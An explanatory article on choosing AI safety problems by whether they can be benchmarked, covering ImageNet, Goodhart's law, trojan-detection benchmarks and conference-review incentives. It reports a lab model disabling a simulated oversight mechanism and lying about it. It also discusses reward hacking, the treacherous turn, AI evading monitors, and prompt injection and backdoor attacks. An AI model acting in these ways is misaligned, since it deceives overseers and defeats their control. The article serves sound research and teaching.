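# Choosing AI Safety Problems by Whether They Can Be Benchmarked

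## Benchmarks and the hazards that AI safety research addresses

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field is young and has many open problems, and its researchers disagree about which deserve the most work. One way to choose is by benchmark tractability, the degree to which a problem can be turned into a benchmark on which ordinary researchers can make visible progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or methods. In 2021 a group of machine learning researchers published a roadmap that made benchmarks the route into safety work. By then, the rest of machine learning had already been organised around benchmarks for decades.

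### How a benchmark works

Machine learning programs, which researchers call models, learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. To test a model fairly, researchers divide their examples before they start. The model learns from the training data. The test data stays out of its reach until the end, for the same reason that a teacher does not hand out the exam paper in advance: a model can memorise answers it has already met, and a perfect score on those would reveal nothing about new cases. The score is usually an average of the mistakes on the test data,

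$$E(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c\big(f(x_k),\, y_k\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $n$ the number of items in the test set, $x_k$ one of those items, such as a photograph, $y_k$ the correct answer for it, and $c$ a penalty (in the simplest case, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one). Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of the practice, count four parts in such a benchmark: the problem, the divided dataset, the scoring metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models.

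They trace the benchmark format to a funder's need to measure progress. In 1966, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Nobody managed it that summer or for a long time after, and the US defence research agency DARPA, which funded much of the early work in AI, needed a way to tell whether anyone was getting closer. In the late 1980s, it settled on publishing data for narrow, concrete problems and scoring every group on examples the group had not seen. Benchmarks therefore steered the choice of research problems from early on, because DARPA wanted problems on which it could see progress.

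The model case is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that its creators ran on part of the collection from 2010. From 2012 each team received 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, and 50,000 more for checking its program during development. The organisers withheld the labels for another 100,000 test photographs. Teams ran their programs on these, sent the answers to a server, and learned their scores when the competition closed. Each photograph had only one label, though many showed several objects, so a program could make five guesses per photograph. The "top-5 error" was the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

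| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-led team | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The best published score on a benchmark at a given time is called the state of the art, and the table shows how it fell over time. It dropped sharply in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple adjustable units. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and the improvement was clear even to people who didn't follow the theory. Russakovsky and colleagues record that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the three previous years together, and that the vast majority of entries used networks of the same general type. The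 later figures in the table come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts the error of a trained human on the task at about 5%. ResNet's error fell below that in 2015, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

*Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, calls the ImageNet competition a catalyst and test bed for deep learning in computer vision, but does not treat it as the cause of the new methods. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type of model older than ImageNet. The benchmark provided a quick, public demonstration that such networks worked at scale, on terms that researchers using rival methods had already accepted.

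Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and journals matter much less than they do in most sciences. Researchers usually post a draft online and submit the paper to one of these conferences, where others in the field recommend accepting or rejecting it. A new state-of-the-art result on a benchmark is evidence that a busy reviewer can grasp at once. Universities and companies look at accepted papers when they hire and promote, and a doctoral student with none at the large conferences will struggle to find an academic post. A problem without a benchmark can therefore be a risky subject for a young researcher, however important it may be.

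### What safety researchers try to prevent

The hazards fall into three broad groups. One is failure under unusual or hostile inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that fails when the lighting or background changes. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution failure, meaning that the system's training did not include that kind of input. An attacker can also cause a failure on purpose. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) reads the page and follows them against its user's wishes.

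Misuse differs from other hazards because the system may work just as its makers designed it. Criminals use AI systems to write material for scams and blackmail, and state-linked attackers use them in hacking operations. The most serious worry is weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

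The remaining group consists of systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In one laboratory experiment described in the report, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted it, made false statements about what it had done. Experts disagree widely about where such behaviour could lead. Some think that losing control of advanced systems could end in human extinction, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the concern is therefore about systems that do not exist yet, which makes it hard to build tests for.

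Three terms recur in discussions of unintended goals:

- **Deception** is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions. The definition concerns outputs and their effects, so it applies whether or not the system has any conscious experience.
- **Power-seeking** is the acquisition of resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task calls for. An agent with the job of tidying one database would fit the description if it collected administrator passwords for the whole network.
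- **Goal misgeneralization** is a system's competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its makers intended.

Regulators use some of the same terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a passage from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models that names deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of a loss of human control over a model.

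The standard example of goal misgeneralization is a simple video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still move through the level skillfully, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. This differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. Here the reward for reaching the coin was reasonable, but the training levels fitted two goals equally well, "get the coin" and "go to that spot", so no one could tell from a perfect score on those levels which goal the agent had learned.

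### What a score can and cannot measure

That last difficulty is an old one in psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality that its users take it to measure. An IQ test is the usual example. The test yields a number, and people draw conclusions from the number about intelligence. The conclusion holds only if the questions cover what we mean by intelligence, and if the score does not mostly reflect schooling or familiarity with the language of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who compare benchmarks with psychological tests, put the point as a small piece of logic:

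$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measurements $M(F)$ of a set of models $F$, together with some assumptions $A$, support an inference $I$. If an assumption is false, the measurements still correctly record what happened on the test, but the inference no longer follows.

Their examination of ImageNet shows that a benchmark can rest on questionable assumptions. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are breeds of dog, so they don't fairly represent the visible world. The five-guess rule can also produce odd scores. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, even if the picture shows a dog on a street. When other researchers rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11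 to 14% worse on the new photographs than on the old ones.

However, the models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, and this pattern is common. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, describes another example in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could. They trained the best-known models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch and found the same ranking. Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that absolute scores seldom carry over even between similar datasets.

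A ranking is enough for engineering progress, where the aim is to learn which method to build on. Safety decisions often require more than a ranking. A hospital considering a diagnostic system wants to know how often it will make a dangerous mistake, not just whether it makes fewer than a rival system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. For instance, leading models can pass medical examinations, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they received.

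A sound measure can also stop tracking its target once people optimise it. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a health ministry begins to rank hospitals by the share of emergency patients who see a doctor within four hours. At first the figure is a decent guide to the quality of care. Then managers find that their jobs depend on it. They can improve it by hiring more doctors, or by leaving patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the four-hour clock has not yet started. Leaving patients outside is cheaper, but it doesn't improve their care.

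ImageNet's model rankings held up through most of a decade of intense competition, even though Goodhart's law cautions against putting competitive pressure on a statistic. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, notes the standard complaint that such pressure may leave researchers with models that exploit quirks of the test data. Under statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test data away, but they put it on the internet and competed over it for years. In his essay, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and doubts that this success will last, because language models learn from huge collections of web text and nobody can be sure which test questions a model has already seen.

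Defenders of benchmarks in safety can fairly point to ImageNet's record, which is better than theory gave reason to expect. Critics can reply that ImageNet had an unusually convenient subject, since a person can look at a photograph and say whether it shows a schnauzer, and a wrong label does no harm. For deception, it is much less clear what the labelled examples would be or who could label them.

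## The argument for choosing problems that can be benchmarked

The proposal grew out of an earlier attempt to give machine learning researchers safety problems they could start on at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought public debate about AI accidents focused too much on superintelligent machines and had become needlessly speculative. They illustrated the problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase to take a quicker route (a harmful side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). People don't have time to check every item it throws away (scalable oversight). While still learning, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Cleaning habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional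 shift).

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem. For side effects, they proposed a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past vases it hasn't been told to spare, with a new layout each time so that it can't memorise a route. For unsafe exploration, they wanted a suite of small worlds with different kinds of trap that could serve as a benchmark. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced something close to this, a set of tiny simulated worlds. Agents trained with two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward well, but failed where that reward left out something the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because the algorithms had no mechanism for handling the difference.

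In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, returned to the list with three co-writers, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented four problems as "ready for research". Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events. Monitoring means spotting hazards, including malicious users and functions hidden inside a model. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, which are hard to write down. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks, that could cause AI systems to fail. For each problem, they gave their reasons for concern and suggested work for the next few years, often building a benchmark or test environment.

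The following year Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside turned the list into a general strategy, which they named pragmatic AI safety. They wanted safety researchers to work the way machine learning researchers do, by breaking a distant goal into small empirical problems, measuring contributions objectively, and persuading anonymous reviewers. *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's guide to building benchmarks, is a practical companion to this strategy. Hendrycks, who directs the center, drafted it with Woodside's help in 2022.

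### The five premises

Hendrycks and his co-writers never laid the argument out in one place. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Machine learning researchers work where they can score progress.
2. Safety problems in that form will draw these researchers in.
3. A simplified problem can keep what matters in the full one.
4. A better score means a safer system.
5. Researchers can put the hazards of advanced AI in this form, either now or by steps.

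The conclusion is that safety researchers, and the people who fund them, should favour problems that can be benchmarked.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people, which researchers can test using career and conference records. The other three are about whether the work does any good. If researchers join the field but their scores don't track safety, the field will produce more papers without making systems safer.

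A benchmark should count only modestly in a problem's favour. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend choosing problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They count a problem as more tractable if it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. A benchmark therefore strengthens the case for a problem on tractability, but doesn't make the problem more important or neglected.

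### Why researchers would come

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that a metric is a sign that somebody has already reduced a problem to a manageable size. It lets researchers compare rival methods on one scale and notice small gains they can build on. They use the history of computer vision to illustrate what happens without one. In the 1980s, vision researchers treated their subject largely as applied mathematics, and many able people studied the geometry of images for years without producing a program that could recognise objects reliably. The deep networks that eventually did so came mostly from tinkering, with researchers using a test set to see which changes helped.

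Safety's poor reputation made it hard to draw people into the field. Hendrycks counted the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2% of them relevant to safety; he and Woodside wanted more than 30%. They reported that many machine learning researchers dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction but considered robustness and uncertainty respectable subjects. A benchmark for robustness lets a student contribute to safety without first taking a position on superintelligence. Hendrycks admitted that his account of these attitudes rested mainly on his own experience, since nobody had surveyed researchers about them for some time.

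Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that datasets, research communities and a culture of safety outlast methods. New methods in machine learning tend to replace old ones, and language-processing techniques from before BERT, an influential 2018 language model, are almost irrelevant today. In their view, someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be in use, but could have built a dataset or trained students who would be professors by 2022. They therefore saw a case for building datasets early, even if every method first tried on them proved worthless.

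ImageNet partly fits this pattern. Its photographs stayed in use as one winning network replaced another, but the contest eventually closed, so a dataset can also stop being useful.

Hendrycks and colleagues give further reasons to start early. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in a system's development. They also cite Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review in the nineteenth century and was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw. They infer that safety methods need time under public scrutiny as well as expert approval.

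### Microcosms

Hendrycks and Woodside call a simplified problem a microcosm if it keeps the essential features of a harder one. In their example, engineers who want to reduce a racing bicycle's drag begin in a wind tunnel, which has no hills or other riders, but where air moves over the frame much as it does on the road. ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs, is another example. Researchers cared about it mainly because a good score predicted good results on other vision tasks, and because some methods that worked there, such as connections that let a signal skip layers of a network, later helped with text and speech.

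Some simplified problems fail this test. Hendrycks and Woodside mention "some gridworlds" as cases where the simplifying assumptions go too far, though they don't say which gridworlds. Hendrycks and colleagues had already advised researchers studying attacks on image classifiers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification.

In both successful examples, people can check the microcosm's results outside it. An engineer can time the wind-tunnel bicycle on a road, and vision researchers could try their ImageNet methods on other tasks. Nobody can make that comparison for a hazard that has not yet occurred, so the claim that a microcosm keeps the essential features rests on an argument about which features are essential.

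### Building a benchmark: the case of trojans

Most benchmarks fail to catch on. The Center for AI Safety says this is because the conditions for success multiply, so a benchmark that is important and well built can still fail if it is miserable to use. The Center's design criteria are mostly about the researchers who might use a benchmark.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that somebody has planted in a model. The model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a building's face recognition system that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such a rule by slipping doctored examples into the training data, for instance by posting them on websites that developers collect data from. Hendrycks and Mazeika see trojans as a microcosm of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can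 still correct it and turns against them when they no longer can.

Suppose a researcher wants a benchmark for detecting trojans. She trains several thousand image classifiers, plants a trigger in half of them, and uses each competing detector to give every classifier a suspicion score.

| Criterion | Reason for it | The trojan benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One overall number | People will not report or remember a dozen | The chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one |
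| Clear floor and ceiling | Researchers avoid a metric that may already have peaked | Guessing earns 50%, a perfect detector 100% |
| Gains of 1% are detectable | Progress accumulates in small steps | Several thousand models in the test set |
| No human graders | They are expensive, and relying on them suggests that nobody has defined success | The builder planted the trojans, so she knows the answers |
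| Low starting score | At 90%, researchers assume that little is left to do | She keeps the kinds of trigger that current detectors often miss |

The demand for 1% gains has a statistical basis. If a method gets a share $a$ of $n$ test items right, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 0.6 with 5,000. A real improvement of one point is too small to detect reliably on the smaller test but starts to become detectable on the larger one, especially since the competing methods are tested on the same items. The center therefore recommends at least a few thousand test examples.

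A benchmark needs many test items to make progress visible. Photographs are cheap to collect, but each test item in the trojan benchmark is a whole trained model, and a university group can afford several thousand of them only if they are small. The need for many items therefore pushes the benchmark away from the large models that people worry about.

The center also recommends including several quite different methods of attack, because a random number generator that varies one property of the trigger can produce endless test cases but adds only one dimension of variety. It warns against mixing images, text and robotics in one benchmark, because few people have the skills for all three. It also advises the researcher to publish a simple detector together with a better one, to show that progress is possible.

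Much of the original problem remains. The misbehaviour does not show up in ordinary testing, the detector has to work without knowing the trigger, and there is a right answer to check against.

The benchmark differs from a treacherous turn mainly in where the hidden behaviour comes from. In a treacherous turn, the bad plan would emerge in training instead of being planted, so no one would have an answer key. The trigger might be the system's own judgement that its overseers could no longer intervene, which is far more abstract than a piece of jewellery. A system capable of planning might also try to hide from the detector, which a small image classifier does not do.

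The even split between trojaned and clean models is artificial as well. A detector that catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would look impressive on the leaderboard. But if only one model in a thousand has a trojan, an inspector who checks a thousand models will get about 50 false alarms and one true alarm.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They wrote that to test trojan detectors properly, researchers need to simulate a contest in which some play attackers and others play auditors, each side adapting to the other. Such a contest restores some of the opponent's cunning, but it fits poorly with the center's advice to keep a benchmark the same for years so that scores remain comparable.

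### From a better score to a safer system

Hendrycks and Woodside think an improvement of a few points can matter even if a sufficiently clever system could exploit whatever weakness remains, and that denying this treats safety as all or nothing. People who defend computer networks try to make attacks harder, and rarely expect to make them impossible. They combine several imperfect defences so that one can stop an attack that another misses.

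Hendrycks and Mazeika express gradual improvement in "nines of reliability". If something succeeds with probability $p$, its number of nines is

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Let $p$ be the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and suppose that this chance never changes. The average wait for the catastrophe is then

$$\frac{1}{1-p} = 10^{k}$$

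years. Two nines give a century and three give a millennium. Each extra nine multiplies the expected survival time by ten, and for this reason they regard work at the top of the scale as still very valuable.

The arithmetic is correct, but $p$ is the chance that the world avoids catastrophe, while a benchmark score is the share of test items a method gets right. A trojan detector might add a nine to its score by improving from 99% to 99.9% on its test set. Whether this raises $p$ depends on how well the test represents the hazard and on what other routes to catastrophe remain open. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves write that a better safety metric improves safety if all else is equal, but that often it is not, because the same method may also make the system more capable in general.

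Amodei and colleagues had listed Goodhart's law among the causes of reward hacking. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that many people read too much into the law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and they stress the word "tend". If every measure were certain to fail under pressure, nobody could ever give a powerful AI system a safe goal, and they don't think the law proves that. They take it to show that a measure under pressure needs something to counteract the pressure. Companies pursue profit, for example, but they seldom hire assassins to kill rival executives, because the state watches for murder and punishes it. Hendrycks and Woodside add that as the pressure on a measure grows, the gap between the measure and the real aim has to shrink or become harder to exploit.

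They also distinguish rules from standards. A tax code consists largely of precise rules, and clever people find loopholes in it. Criminal courts apply looser standards, such as intent and reasonableness, which a judge or jury interprets, and defendants rarely escape a murder charge through a gap in the definition.

This is a sensible account of how to restrain a powerful system, but it raises a problem for benchmarks. A benchmark has fixed questions, a single number and no human graders, so it looks much more like a tax code than a court. These features attract researchers, but they also remove the judgement that Hendrycks and Woodside rely on to resist gaming. The remaining safeguards are peer reviewers, who may notice that a method exploits a quirk of the test, and the efforts of the benchmark's makers to set a good example with their own research.

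### Hazards that have not yet appeared

Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative hazards from advanced AI and match each with research problems that could reduce it. For deception, they propose anomaly detection, trojan detection, and research on honest AI, which compares what a model appears to represent internally with what it outputs. For power-seeking, they propose "power aversion". For example, one model might estimate how much power a task requires, and agents would be penalized for acquiring more.

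Hendrycks and Mazeika rate twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Honest AI and power aversion both score three on importance and neglectedness and two on tractability. Adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), which already had benchmarks, also scores two on tractability. Only machine learning for cyberdefence scores three on tractability, while transparency, value clarification and cooperative AI score one. They call these values rough estimates. The tractability rating for power aversion looks like a forecast, since they describe methods that someone might develop one day and name no existing benchmark.

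The argument depends heavily on the words "by steps" in premise 5. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that people have to think about distant dangers before anyone can measure them. Storytellers imagined artificial servants that escape control, philosophers turned the worry into arguments, and scientists could then look for parts of it to test. Hendrycks and Woodside advise researchers to work on subjects that fall between those so confused that nobody can tell whether an idea has helped and those so settled that the easy gains are gone. It also helps to keep a list of ideas that are not yet feasible and to revisit it whenever AI systems improve.

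Hendrycks and colleagues applied this to dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow, and suggested screening for them with a constantly changing set of tests. They warned, however, that an advanced AI system might hide its behaviour from its monitors. Simulated organisms in one experiment did something similar, evolving to recognise when they were being observed and playing dead until the observation ended. Volkswagen also sold cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but not on the road.

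### What the proposal's authors conceded

The Center for AI Safety accepts that people can game any benchmark, some more easily than others, and that reviewers sometimes fail to notice. It also accepts that solving a benchmark does not solve the problem behind it, so someone then has to build a new one that exposes what the old one missed. It warns that most ideas for benchmarks are bad or premature, and that the hardest part of making one is turning a vague notion into something measurable without losing its point.

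Hendrycks and colleagues said their list of problems was not exhaustive and argued that safety needs progress on all four. They compared them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one slice may stop a hazard that slips through another. They expected policy and governance to matter as well as technical work.

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted their approach to complement existing ones, not replace them, which is relevant to the later charge that it neglects harder problems. They objected that research that starts by assuming an all-powerful superintelligence gets little feedback and rules out useful partial measures. They still thought the assumption was a useful exercise, as long as it did not govern every research agenda.

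## How publication norms reward benchmark gains

The first premise is that machine learning researchers work on problems where they can score progress, in large part because papers on those problems take less work to produce. Without a benchmark, a doctoral student with a new idea for detecting trojans, for example, has to train the test models herself and defend her choice of triggers to reviewers who may suspect she picked ones that suit her method. She has to rebuild rival detectors from their published descriptions, well enough that nobody accuses her of weakening them. She also has to persuade the reviewers that her scoring method is meaningful. Failing at any of these steps can get the paper rejected, even though none of them involves her idea.

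When a benchmark exists, a researcher downloads the test models and the leading detector's code, changes the part her idea concerns, and runs the scoring script. Her main evidence is a table showing that her method scores higher than the earlier ones, which a reviewer can read within a minute.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) describe the same savings across the field in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of how researchers use datasets. Rich institutions pay to collect and label the data, and an agreed measure spares researchers a long argument about how much a contribution is worth. Koch and colleagues add that benchmarks let machine learning rely less on slower checks such as peer review and theory.

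Datasets and code have become much easier to get. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five large AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. The rise began before the conferences introduced checklists covering these details, so the checklists don't fully explain it.

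Even when a benchmark's data is free, researchers must still pay for computing. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that as competitive systems become more expensive to build, well-funded company laboratories increasingly win the prestige and citations that come with a top score. Doctoral students have little reason to compete on a benchmark that only those laboratories can top.

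### What influential papers emphasise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It uses more than 3,500 annotated sentences to identify what each paper presented as a merit. Performance was a merit in 96% of the papers, usually as a measured improvement on earlier work. Quantitative evidence was one in 85%, and novelty in 77%. But 68% of the papers mentioned no need outside the research community, and 4% made a rigorous case that their work met one.

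Identifying a paper's values takes judgement. After correcting for chance, pairs of readers agreed only moderately on individual papers, though they agreed closely on which values were most common. The sample is a bigger limitation because it includes only papers that were accepted and then heavily cited. Without a matching set of rejected or ignored papers, the study can describe successful papers but can't show how much their performance claims contributed to that success.

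Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers crowd onto the same tests. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and benchmark results. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, after a slight correction for small samples. For comparison, the World Bank puts the coefficient for income in South Africa, the most unequal country on its list, at 0.63. Concentration had grown since 2015, even after adjusting for the size and age of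 each task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers built new datasets for their tasks, but others used them less than datasets borrowed from other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that task, yet researchers used borrowed ones 57.8% of the time. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used datasets developed for that purpose. Authors may care more about using a dataset that readers recognize than one that closely fits the task.

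In language research, concentration rose more slowly, and the median task borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label. If so, researchers' reliance on old benchmarks depends partly on how hard it is to make new ones.

Other studies have also found that papers concentrate on a few datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) matched papers to the datasets they used and found that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, also found that a small group of benchmarks dominated the experiments.

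All three studies count uses of datasets, so they cannot detect a researcher who dropped a problem because it had no dataset. They show that researchers who have a choice of tests concentrate on a few. The stronger claim, that researchers avoid problems they cannot score, rests on the incentives and on the testimony of people in the field.

Jacob Steinhardt, a supporter of benchmarks who worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists of safety problems, wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* with Zachary Lipton in 2018. They complained that authors often failed to identify where their gains came from, for example by crediting a new network design when the improvement came from more careful tuning of its settings. Readers can then draw the wrong lesson from a real improvement.

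### Reviewing at record volume

A result that reviewers can check quickly should count for more when they disagree about everything else, and two experiments suggest that they disagree a lot. In one, the chairs of NeurIPS 2014 sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

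Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality all reviewers would recognise, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is a personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, the variance from shared quality was 1.28 and the variance from personal opinion 1.27. About half of the variation in scores was therefore a matter of who happened to read the paper.

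The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate, 22.7%, would have disagreed on $2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773$, or 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but their disagreement rate was closer to the random rate than to zero.

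This noise could push authors towards benchmarks. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, and concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at identifying the best. A clear gain over a strong baseline is an easy way to keep a paper from looking weak.

Noise in reviewing also favors students who submit more papers. Suppose each submission has a one-in-four chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent. A student who submits one ambitious paper a year then has a 25% chance of an acceptance, while a student who submits four modest ones has a 68% chance ($1 - 0.75^4$) of at least one. The real gap is smaller, because students can resubmit rejected papers and one student's papers tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses. But benchmark work makes it easier to submit four papers.

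Neither experiment compared papers that led with a benchmark gain against papers that did not, so the first of these effects remains a guess. The noise may even weaken the incentive, because it makes acceptance less certain even for a paper with a better score.

Submissions have since reached record numbers. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML received 26,600 in 2026, which *Rejoinder* (2026) calls the most any machine learning conference had received until then. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions and that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per reviewer.

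Many people in the field expect this to damage reviewing. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper, predicts that each paper will get less attention and that decisions will become more erratic. Conferences have tried to make authors share the reviewing, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who would review in return, according to ICLR's count, cited in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

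The evidence that growth in submissions has made decisions more arbitrary is weaker than the complaints suggest. Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the disagreement rate hardly changed. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) simulated second committees from nine years of public ICLR scores and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend while submissions grew about 24-fold. Huang calls the headline figures exploratory, the method tended to make reviewers look more consistent than they were in the 2021 experiment, and the data end in 2025. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* points out that the ICLR totals do not show that any individual reviewer had more to read.

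### Whether the rankings deserve the attention

The scientific defence of chasing state-of-the-art results is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures in ten classes that include frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, so a student with one modest computer could learn something about which designs would work at scale.

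Hardt's defence applies only to models that learn one task from the same training data, which language models do not. One language model may outrank another because its training data included more material like the test, and Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a separate problem, familiar from the theory of voting. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks:

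| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, against A only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after C and D enter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after C and D enter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Model A ranks above model B until models C and D join. C and D do poorly on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, which puts B on top even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes. A single safety score that combines tests for toxic language, resistance to attack and honesty will have the same problem.

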